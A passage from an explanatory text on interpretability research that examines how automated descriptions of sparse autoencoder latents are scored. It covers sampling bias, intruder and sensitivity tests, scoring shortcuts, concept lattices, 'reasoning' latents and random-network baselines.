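*Sparse Transformer* (2026) gives a typical recent example, though it tests the neurons of a network built to be sparse, not the latents of an SAE. For each of 100 neurons, GPT-4o-mini described the contexts that activated the neuron most strongly, then classified 20 new passages, ten that activated it and ten that didn't. On average it classified 87% correctly, compared with 57% for the neurons of a dense network and 50% expected from guessing. SAEBench uses a similar measure, which *Does higher interpretability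 imply better utility?* (2025) defines as the share of new passages that the LLM judge classifies correctly.

What a score of 87% means depends on how the researchers chose the ten active and the ten silent passages.

### What the examples leave out

In a half-space, the strongest examples are the ones furthest from the boundary, so they reveal little about where the boundary is. Suppose a latent fires on 100 tokens from chess commentary, with an average activation of 8, and on 900 tokens from passages with nothing in common, with an average activation of 1. An explainer that sees only the top 20 examples would write "chess".

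The judge rejects nearly all silent passages, since few passages are about chess. Its accuracy on a test with equal numbers of active and silent examples then depends on how researchers sample the active ones:

| Active examples in the test | Share about chess | Accuracy of "chess" |
|---|---|---|
| The strongest only | 100% | 100% |
| Sampled in proportion to activation | 47% | 74% |
| Sampled evenly from all firings | 10% | 55% |

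The description covers a tenth of the latent's firings in every row.

Testing on random silent passages hides the opposite mistake, a description that is too broad. Suppose a latent fires on all chess passages and nothing else, and the explainer describes it as "games". If 1% of all passages are about games, the judge wrongly accepts only 1% of the silent ones, so its accuracy is 99.5% when half the test passages are silent. But if chess makes up 0.01% of all passages, only about one in every 100 passages that fit the description activates the latent. If the silent passages were all about other games, the judge would get every one wrong, which would reveal the mistake.

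Both mistakes occur in practice. *SAEExplainer* (2026) describes a latent that Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing latents, labelled as instructions for web development. Texts written to fit this label did not activate the latent, because it responded to one programming language, Dart. Another latent was labelled "third-person singular verbs", but it responded specifically to the word "Hates" in film titles.

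*Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* had already found in 2023 that descriptions scored significantly lower on random text fragments alone than on a mixture of top and random fragments, although SAE latents still did better than the alternatives. Zhang and colleagues later asked a language model to write rules for randomly chosen latents of Gemma-2-2B. It produced a rule for 79% of them, but only 26% passed a test on new tokens. To pass, a rule had to be at least 75% accurate, averaged over tokens inside and outside the latent's region. They conclude that a rule usually describes only the core of a latent's region.

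### Harder tests

One remedy is to sample from the whole range of activations. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gave the explainer up to ten top examples and five from each quarter of the latent's nonzero activations. The judge's test covered the same quarters and also included a harder set of non-activating passages, on which another latent with a similar decoder direction fires. If the description is "chess", these passages are likely to be about something close to chess.

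*Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) removes the description. The judge sees five passages and has to find the intruder, the only one that doesn't activate the latent. The other four come from the same tenth of the latent's activations, so results can be compared between weak and strong activations. The intruder activates some other latent but isn't chosen to resemble the four, so the judge may be able to find it by noticing only a vague theme that the four share.

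An intruder can sometimes be identified without recognizing the context in which a latent fires. In *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) gave a language model the same kind of five-way choice for 141 latents from Boltz-1, a model that predicts protein structures, using stretches of protein in place of text. The language model found the intruder 34% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. A simple rule that compared only which amino acids the latent fired on scored 36%. Of the 17 latents that passed with the language model as judge, 16 also passed with the rule. The prompt had told the judge to start from the amino acids, which probably encouraged it to rely on them. Jedryszek and Crook recommend using intruders with the same amino acids, so that the judge has to recognize the context.

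They applied the same idea to the written descriptions. A description such as "zinc-binding histidines" contains two claims, one about the amino acid and one about its context. To test the claim about context, they compared the histidines where the latent fires with other histidines, rather than with all amino acids. All 17 claims about amino acids held up, but only 11 of the 16 testable claims about context did. A comparison with all amino acids would have made claims about context look correct when the amino acid alone explained the match.

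With images, researchers can generate the near misses they need. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) uses synthetic images in which one attribute changes at a time and checks whether the latents matched to that attribute respond in the right direction. Very wide SAEs could do worse on this test than moderately wide ones.

These tests mostly check whether a description excludes enough inputs. Tian and colleagues looked for the opposite failure, inputs that ought to activate a latent but don't. They showed GPT-4.1-mini 15 passages that activate a latent, without a description, and asked it to write 10 similar ones. A latent's sensitivity is the share of the new passages that activate it.

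They applied this to a Gemma Scope SAE with about a million latents. Of 1,347 latents with an interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 fired on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 on a fifth or fewer. To check the quality of the new passages, people compared new passages with real examples, without knowing which were which. They rated 79% of the passages that had failed to activate a latent as indistinguishable from the real examples, compared with 83% of the passages that had activated it.

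Most latents do well, but about 6% of those with excellent scores miss at least half of the inputs that seem to belong. The true share could be higher, because Tian and colleagues excluded rare latents and those that often stopped firing on shortened passages, which left 2,061 of the 10,000 latents they had sampled. Average sensitivity also fell as SAEs became wider.

An explainer can run tests like these before choosing a description. *SAGE* (2025) has a language model propose several explanations for a latent, test them on the SAE and revise them. A latent that responds to several distinct patterns can therefore get more than one explanation.

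### When the score measures something else

A judge could also score well without using the description. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined the fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia for 500 latents of GPT-2 small. The active examples are 17-token excerpts cut around the token with the strongest activation, so that token is in the exact centre 91% of the time. A rule that answers yes whenever the centre token is marked reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on active and silent examples) of 0.979. The language models that read the descriptions scored 0.838.

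Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the program that placed them. When the marks on silent examples are placed at random instead, the rule scores 0.880, still higher than the judges. A second rule, which only counts the marks and doesn't depend on this part of the reconstruction, scores 0.969.

None of this proves that the judges took the shortcut, and they rarely followed the centre mark in the few cases where it pointed to the wrong answer. Chen also had one judge score 49 latents on both the stored excerpts and longer passages cut at random positions. The average score fell from 0.478 to 0.331 on the longer passages, but the latents stayed in roughly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.73. When Chen shuffled the descriptions among the latents, the score on the longer passages fell to 0.013, so this judge was using the descriptions. A score means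 little without this control, which is easy to run.

Rankings of latents can also change with the random draw of examples. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored the same latents repeatedly, changing one choice at a time: the text collection, the random draw of examples, the explainer or the wording of the description. For simulation scores on the small model Pythia-160M, the random draw accounted for 59% of the variance, while the type of SAE accounted for less than 7%. Average scores hardly changed, but the scores of individual latents did. With simulation or detection, the ten best latents on one draw overlapped with the ten best on another about as much as two random sets of ten from 250 latents, which share 0.4 latents on average.

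Part of the explanation may be that many latents are about equally easy to describe, so small differences decide the order. But if someone picks a latent for further study because it came first in one such ranking, it probably came first by luck.

### Two directions that need not agree

Finding a latent for a concept and finding a concept for a latent are different problems. Zhang and colleagues relate them with formal concept analysis, a branch of mathematics about which objects have which attributes. Here the objects are inputs, and an input has attribute $i$ if latent $i$ fires on it. Two maps connect sets of inputs $A$ with sets of latents $M$:

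$$f(A) = \{\, i : \text{latent } i \text{ fires on every input in } A \,\}$$

$$g(M) = \{\, x : \text{every latent in } M \text{ fires on } x \,\}$$

The second map gives the joint region of $M$ within the data, and for an empty $M$ it gives all the inputs. Adding inputs to $A$ can only remove latents from $f(A)$, and adding latents to $M$ can only remove inputs from $g(M)$. $A \subseteq g(M)$ exactly when $M \subseteq f(A)$, because both mean that every latent in $M$ fires on every input in $A$.

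Applying $f$ and then $g$ gives the closure of $A$, $g(f(A))$, which is the smallest joint region that contains $A$. If the closure equals $A$ and $f(A)$ isn't empty, the SAE's latents can pick out $A$ exactly. If the closure is larger than $A$, no combination of latents that each fire on every input in $A$ can exclude the extra inputs.

An invented SAE with three latents and 35 photographs shows how this works:

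| Photographs | Latent 1 | Latent 2 | Latent 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 tigers | fires | fires | fires |
| 5 zebras | fires | fires | silent |
| 10 house cats | fires | silent | fires |
| 10 cars | silent | silent | fires |

Latents 1 and 3 both fire on all 20 photographs of tigers and house cats, and no other photograph activates both, so the closure adds nothing. Together, the two latents pick out cats, although latent 1 also fires on zebras and latent 3 on cars. For the zebras, $f$ gives latents 1 and 2, whose joint region also contains the tigers, so no joint region contains the zebras without the tigers.

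Now suppose the only labels available are "tigers", "zebras", "house cats" and "cars". The best single latent for zebras is latent 2, with a precision of 1/3, a recall of 1 and an F1 of 0.5. But the best label for latent 2 is "tigers", with an F1 of 0.8. A researcher looking for zebras would be right to choose latent 2, and a researcher labelling latent 2 would be right to call it a tiger latent. Adding "striped animals" to the labels would give latent 2 an F1 of 1.

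Each set of inputs that equals its own closure forms a pair with the latents that fire on every input in the set. These pairs, ordered by which sets contain which others, form the concept lattice. The example has six pairs. The tigers lie inside both "tigers and zebras" and "tigers and house cats", and neither of those sets contains the other, so the lattice, unlike most human classifications, isn't a tree.

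Zhang and colleagues measured the disagreement on twelve partly overlapping clusters in the plane. They call a cluster a parent if its closure contains another whole cluster, and a child if it lies inside another cluster's closure while its own contains no other. (By this definition, zebras are a parent of tigers.) For each cluster, they found the joint region that matched it best, then found the cluster that best labeled that region. The label differed from the original cluster for 83% of parents in ReLU SAEs and 80% in TopK SAEs, but for only 2.5% and 4.8% of children. When a parent's region got the wrong label, it was usually the cluster that the parent's closure covered most completely, as with the tigers.

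The clusters were designed without a hierarchy, so the parent-child relationships between latents came from where the latents' boundaries happened to lie. A hierarchy of latents therefore doesn't necessarily reflect a hierarchy of concepts.

### Letters and their neighbours

A single missed input removes a latent from $f(A)$, and real latents miss too many inputs for exact closures to be useful. Zhang and colleagues therefore matched each first letter to a single latent in each SAE. Only 5% of these latents matched their letter closely, and most fired on far too many tokens. The share was also 5% when they chose the latent with the best F1 instead of the smallest one that covered the letter.

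The latent for B, for instance, also fires on "getBean" and "listBox". "B near the start" might be a better, though still imperfect, description, since the latents fire on 25–90% of tokens with their letter in second place but on only 3–27% of tokens with it in neither of the first two places. For the latents that were too broad, the researchers tried four simple descriptions and a rule written by a language model. Each typically had an F1 of only 0.55 to 0.65 on the whole vocabulary.

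An ordinary test would not have revealed this. One rule for B scored 0.93 on held-out tokens, but its F1 on the whole vocabulary was 0.55. The held-out samples contained equal numbers of tokens from each group, so accepting too many tokens lowered a description's score only slightly. On such samples, "contains the letter" scored 0.78, while "starts with the letter" scored 0.56.

The regions where latents fire also rarely nest the way human concepts do. For example, tokens that start with "tw" are a special case of tokens that start with T, but in one SAE the smallest latent that covers them is the one for W. Among 58,104 pairs of a concept and a special case of it, only 0.8% had latents whose regions were nested in the same way. In 39% of the pairs, both concepts had the same latent.

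The reverse direction worked better, but only when the larger latent fired rarely. Zhang and colleagues looked for latents whose tokens mostly lay inside another latent's region, such as latents for Reuters and CNN inside one for news media. When the larger latent fired on less than 1% of tokens, the smaller latent's concept was a kind of the larger one's in 70% of cases, compared with only 3% when the larger latent fired on more than 10% of tokens. Most of the smaller latents lay inside a latent that fired on more than 10% of tokens.

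Zhang and colleagues point out that part of the difference between the directions comes from the set-up. A language model can write a description for any set of tokens, but an SAE has a fixed set of latents. The tokens also had no surrounding text, so the results cover only vocabulary and spelling.

### Categories without names

Latent 3 in the example fires on photographs of tigers, house cats and cars. It looks like a mixture, and a common explanation is that the SAE has failed to separate two concepts. The photographs may instead share something people have no word for.

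Zhang and colleagues summarize two recent arguments for the second view. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) argue that people and machines share some concepts but not others. They propose inventing new words for the machine's concepts and teaching them to the model. Cammarata (2026) argues that neurons thought to mix concepts often detect a single coherent pattern. On this account, the Inception v1 neuron that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars detects a shape that both have.

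Zhang and colleagues hold that whether a latent is mixed depends on the list of human concepts researchers compare it to. Latent 2, for example, is mixed if the labels are "tigers" and "zebras" but pure if they include "striped animals". But this approach can't settle the dispute, because *any* set of inputs counts as a single concept if researchers add it to the list.

A coherent category should extend to new cases. If the neuron in Inception v1 detects a shape that cats and cars share, it should also fire on other objects with that shape, and stop firing on a cat photographed from an angle that hides the shape. If it only combines two separate detectors, we have no reason to expect either result.

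Both kinds probably exist. The earlier example of one neuron and four mutually exclusive features shows that a network can benefit from a neuron that fires for two features with nothing in common. By contrast, Zhang and colleagues found joint regions that were easier to describe than the latents behind them. In 7 of the 37 joint regions for which a rule worked well, a language model identified nothing in common between the two latents, yet the inputs on which both fired formed a clean concept, such as chemical elements, metals and minerals. The same study also provides a reason not to rely on a model's impression of coherence, because a language model judged that a joint region captured what its two latents share about as often in the well-described cases (38%) as in the others (37%).

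### Latents labelled "reasoning"

The most important labels, such as "reasoning", are often the hardest to check. Several groups have looked for latents that represent reasoning by selecting those whose activations differ most between texts in which a model works through a problem and texts that contain no reasoning. But texts with reasoning also contain more words like "wait", "but" and "let", so a latent that only detects such words would also be selected.

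In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested whether latents that seem to detect reasoning respond to particular words. In each of 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, they selected the 100 latents whose activation differed most between text with and without reasoning. For each latent, they found the words that activated it most and inserted a few of them into texts without any reasoning. The inserted words activated between 45% and 90% of the latents, depending on the combination.

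For the remaining latents, a language model searched for and reliably found two kinds of counterexamples, which were texts that contained no reasoning but still activated the latent, and paraphrases of reasoning that no longer activated it. None of the latents met the researchers' criteria for a genuine reasoning latent, which must fire on reasoning, not fire on the typical vocabulary alone, and still fire when the reasoning is paraphrased.

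The criteria are strict, and a determined search will find exceptions to almost any classifier. Counterexamples show that a latent doesn't track reasoning perfectly, but they don't measure how often it is wrong on ordinary text. The word-insertion test is stronger evidence against a reasoning interpretation because it doesn't depend on such a search.

Ma and colleagues also explain why an SAE might capture the words rather than the reasoning. Suppose the vector for a passage of reasoning has a component of length 1 along one direction, for the word "wait", and another of length 1 spread over 100 perpendicular directions, for all the ways in which reasoning can vary. The second component then has a length of only about 0.1 in each direction. With one latent per direction and an L1 penalty of weight $\lambda$, the best value for each latent is $\lambda/2$ smaller than the true value, or zero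 if the true value is below $\lambda/2$. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the latent for "wait" has a value of 0.75 and nearly all the others are zero. Ma and colleagues' theorem implies that the SAE retains at most 1.4% of the second component's squared length in this case.

The derivation fixes the latents in advance. A real SAE could learn a latent for each common way of reasoning, as SAEs do when they tile a curved concept. But each of these latents would cover only a small part of reasoning, so the label "reasoning" would be too broad for any one of them.

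### Good scores on random networks

If a score shows that an SAE has found something the network learned, it should be low for a network that has learned nothing. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia models of many sizes and on versions with random parameters (*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*). In many settings, automated interpretability scores and measures of reconstruction were similar for the trained and random models.

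The descriptions of the random networks' latents can be correct. Even a random network computes its vectors from the input tokens, so a latent can fire on a particular word, and a description such as "the word 'river'" can easily score well. A high score therefore doesn't show that the network has computed anything beyond the words it received. Heap and colleagues recommend running the same evaluation on a randomized network as a baseline and measuring how abstract the latents are.

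### From firing to use

An accurate description of when a latent fires doesn't show whether the model uses the latent, and the word "causal" in this literature can obscure the difference. *SAEExplainer* counts it as causal evidence when texts written from a description activate the latent, and Ma and colleagues call their word insertion causal too. Both methods change the input and observe the latent, but showing that the model uses the latent requires changing it and observing the output.

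The usual way to test a description by its predicted effect on the output is to set the latent to zero on inputs where it fires, or to add its decoder direction where it doesn't. The output should then change as the description predicts, and changing other latents by a similar amount shouldn't have the same effect. The absorption experiment with the word "short", described earlier, met this standard.

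Even a clear effect on the output may not confirm the description. Ma and colleagues point out that strengthening a latent for the word "wait" could make a model write "wait" more often and change the style of its answers, even if the latent has nothing to do with reflection. In their small steering test, the benchmark results hardly changed. Adding a large multiple of a decoder direction can also push the vector into regions of activation space that no real input reaches, where the model's behaviour is weak evidence of what it normally does.

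No effect is ambiguous as well. If several latents carry the same information, the model may manage without any one of them.

Some uses of SAEs don't need this kind of evidence. Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs are most useful for discovering concepts that nobody thought to look for, such as what makes people click on a headline. A latent might lead researchers to suspect that headlines about protest get more clicks. They can then label the headlines for protest themselves and count the clicks, and the result won't depend on where the latent's boundary lies or how the model uses the latent.
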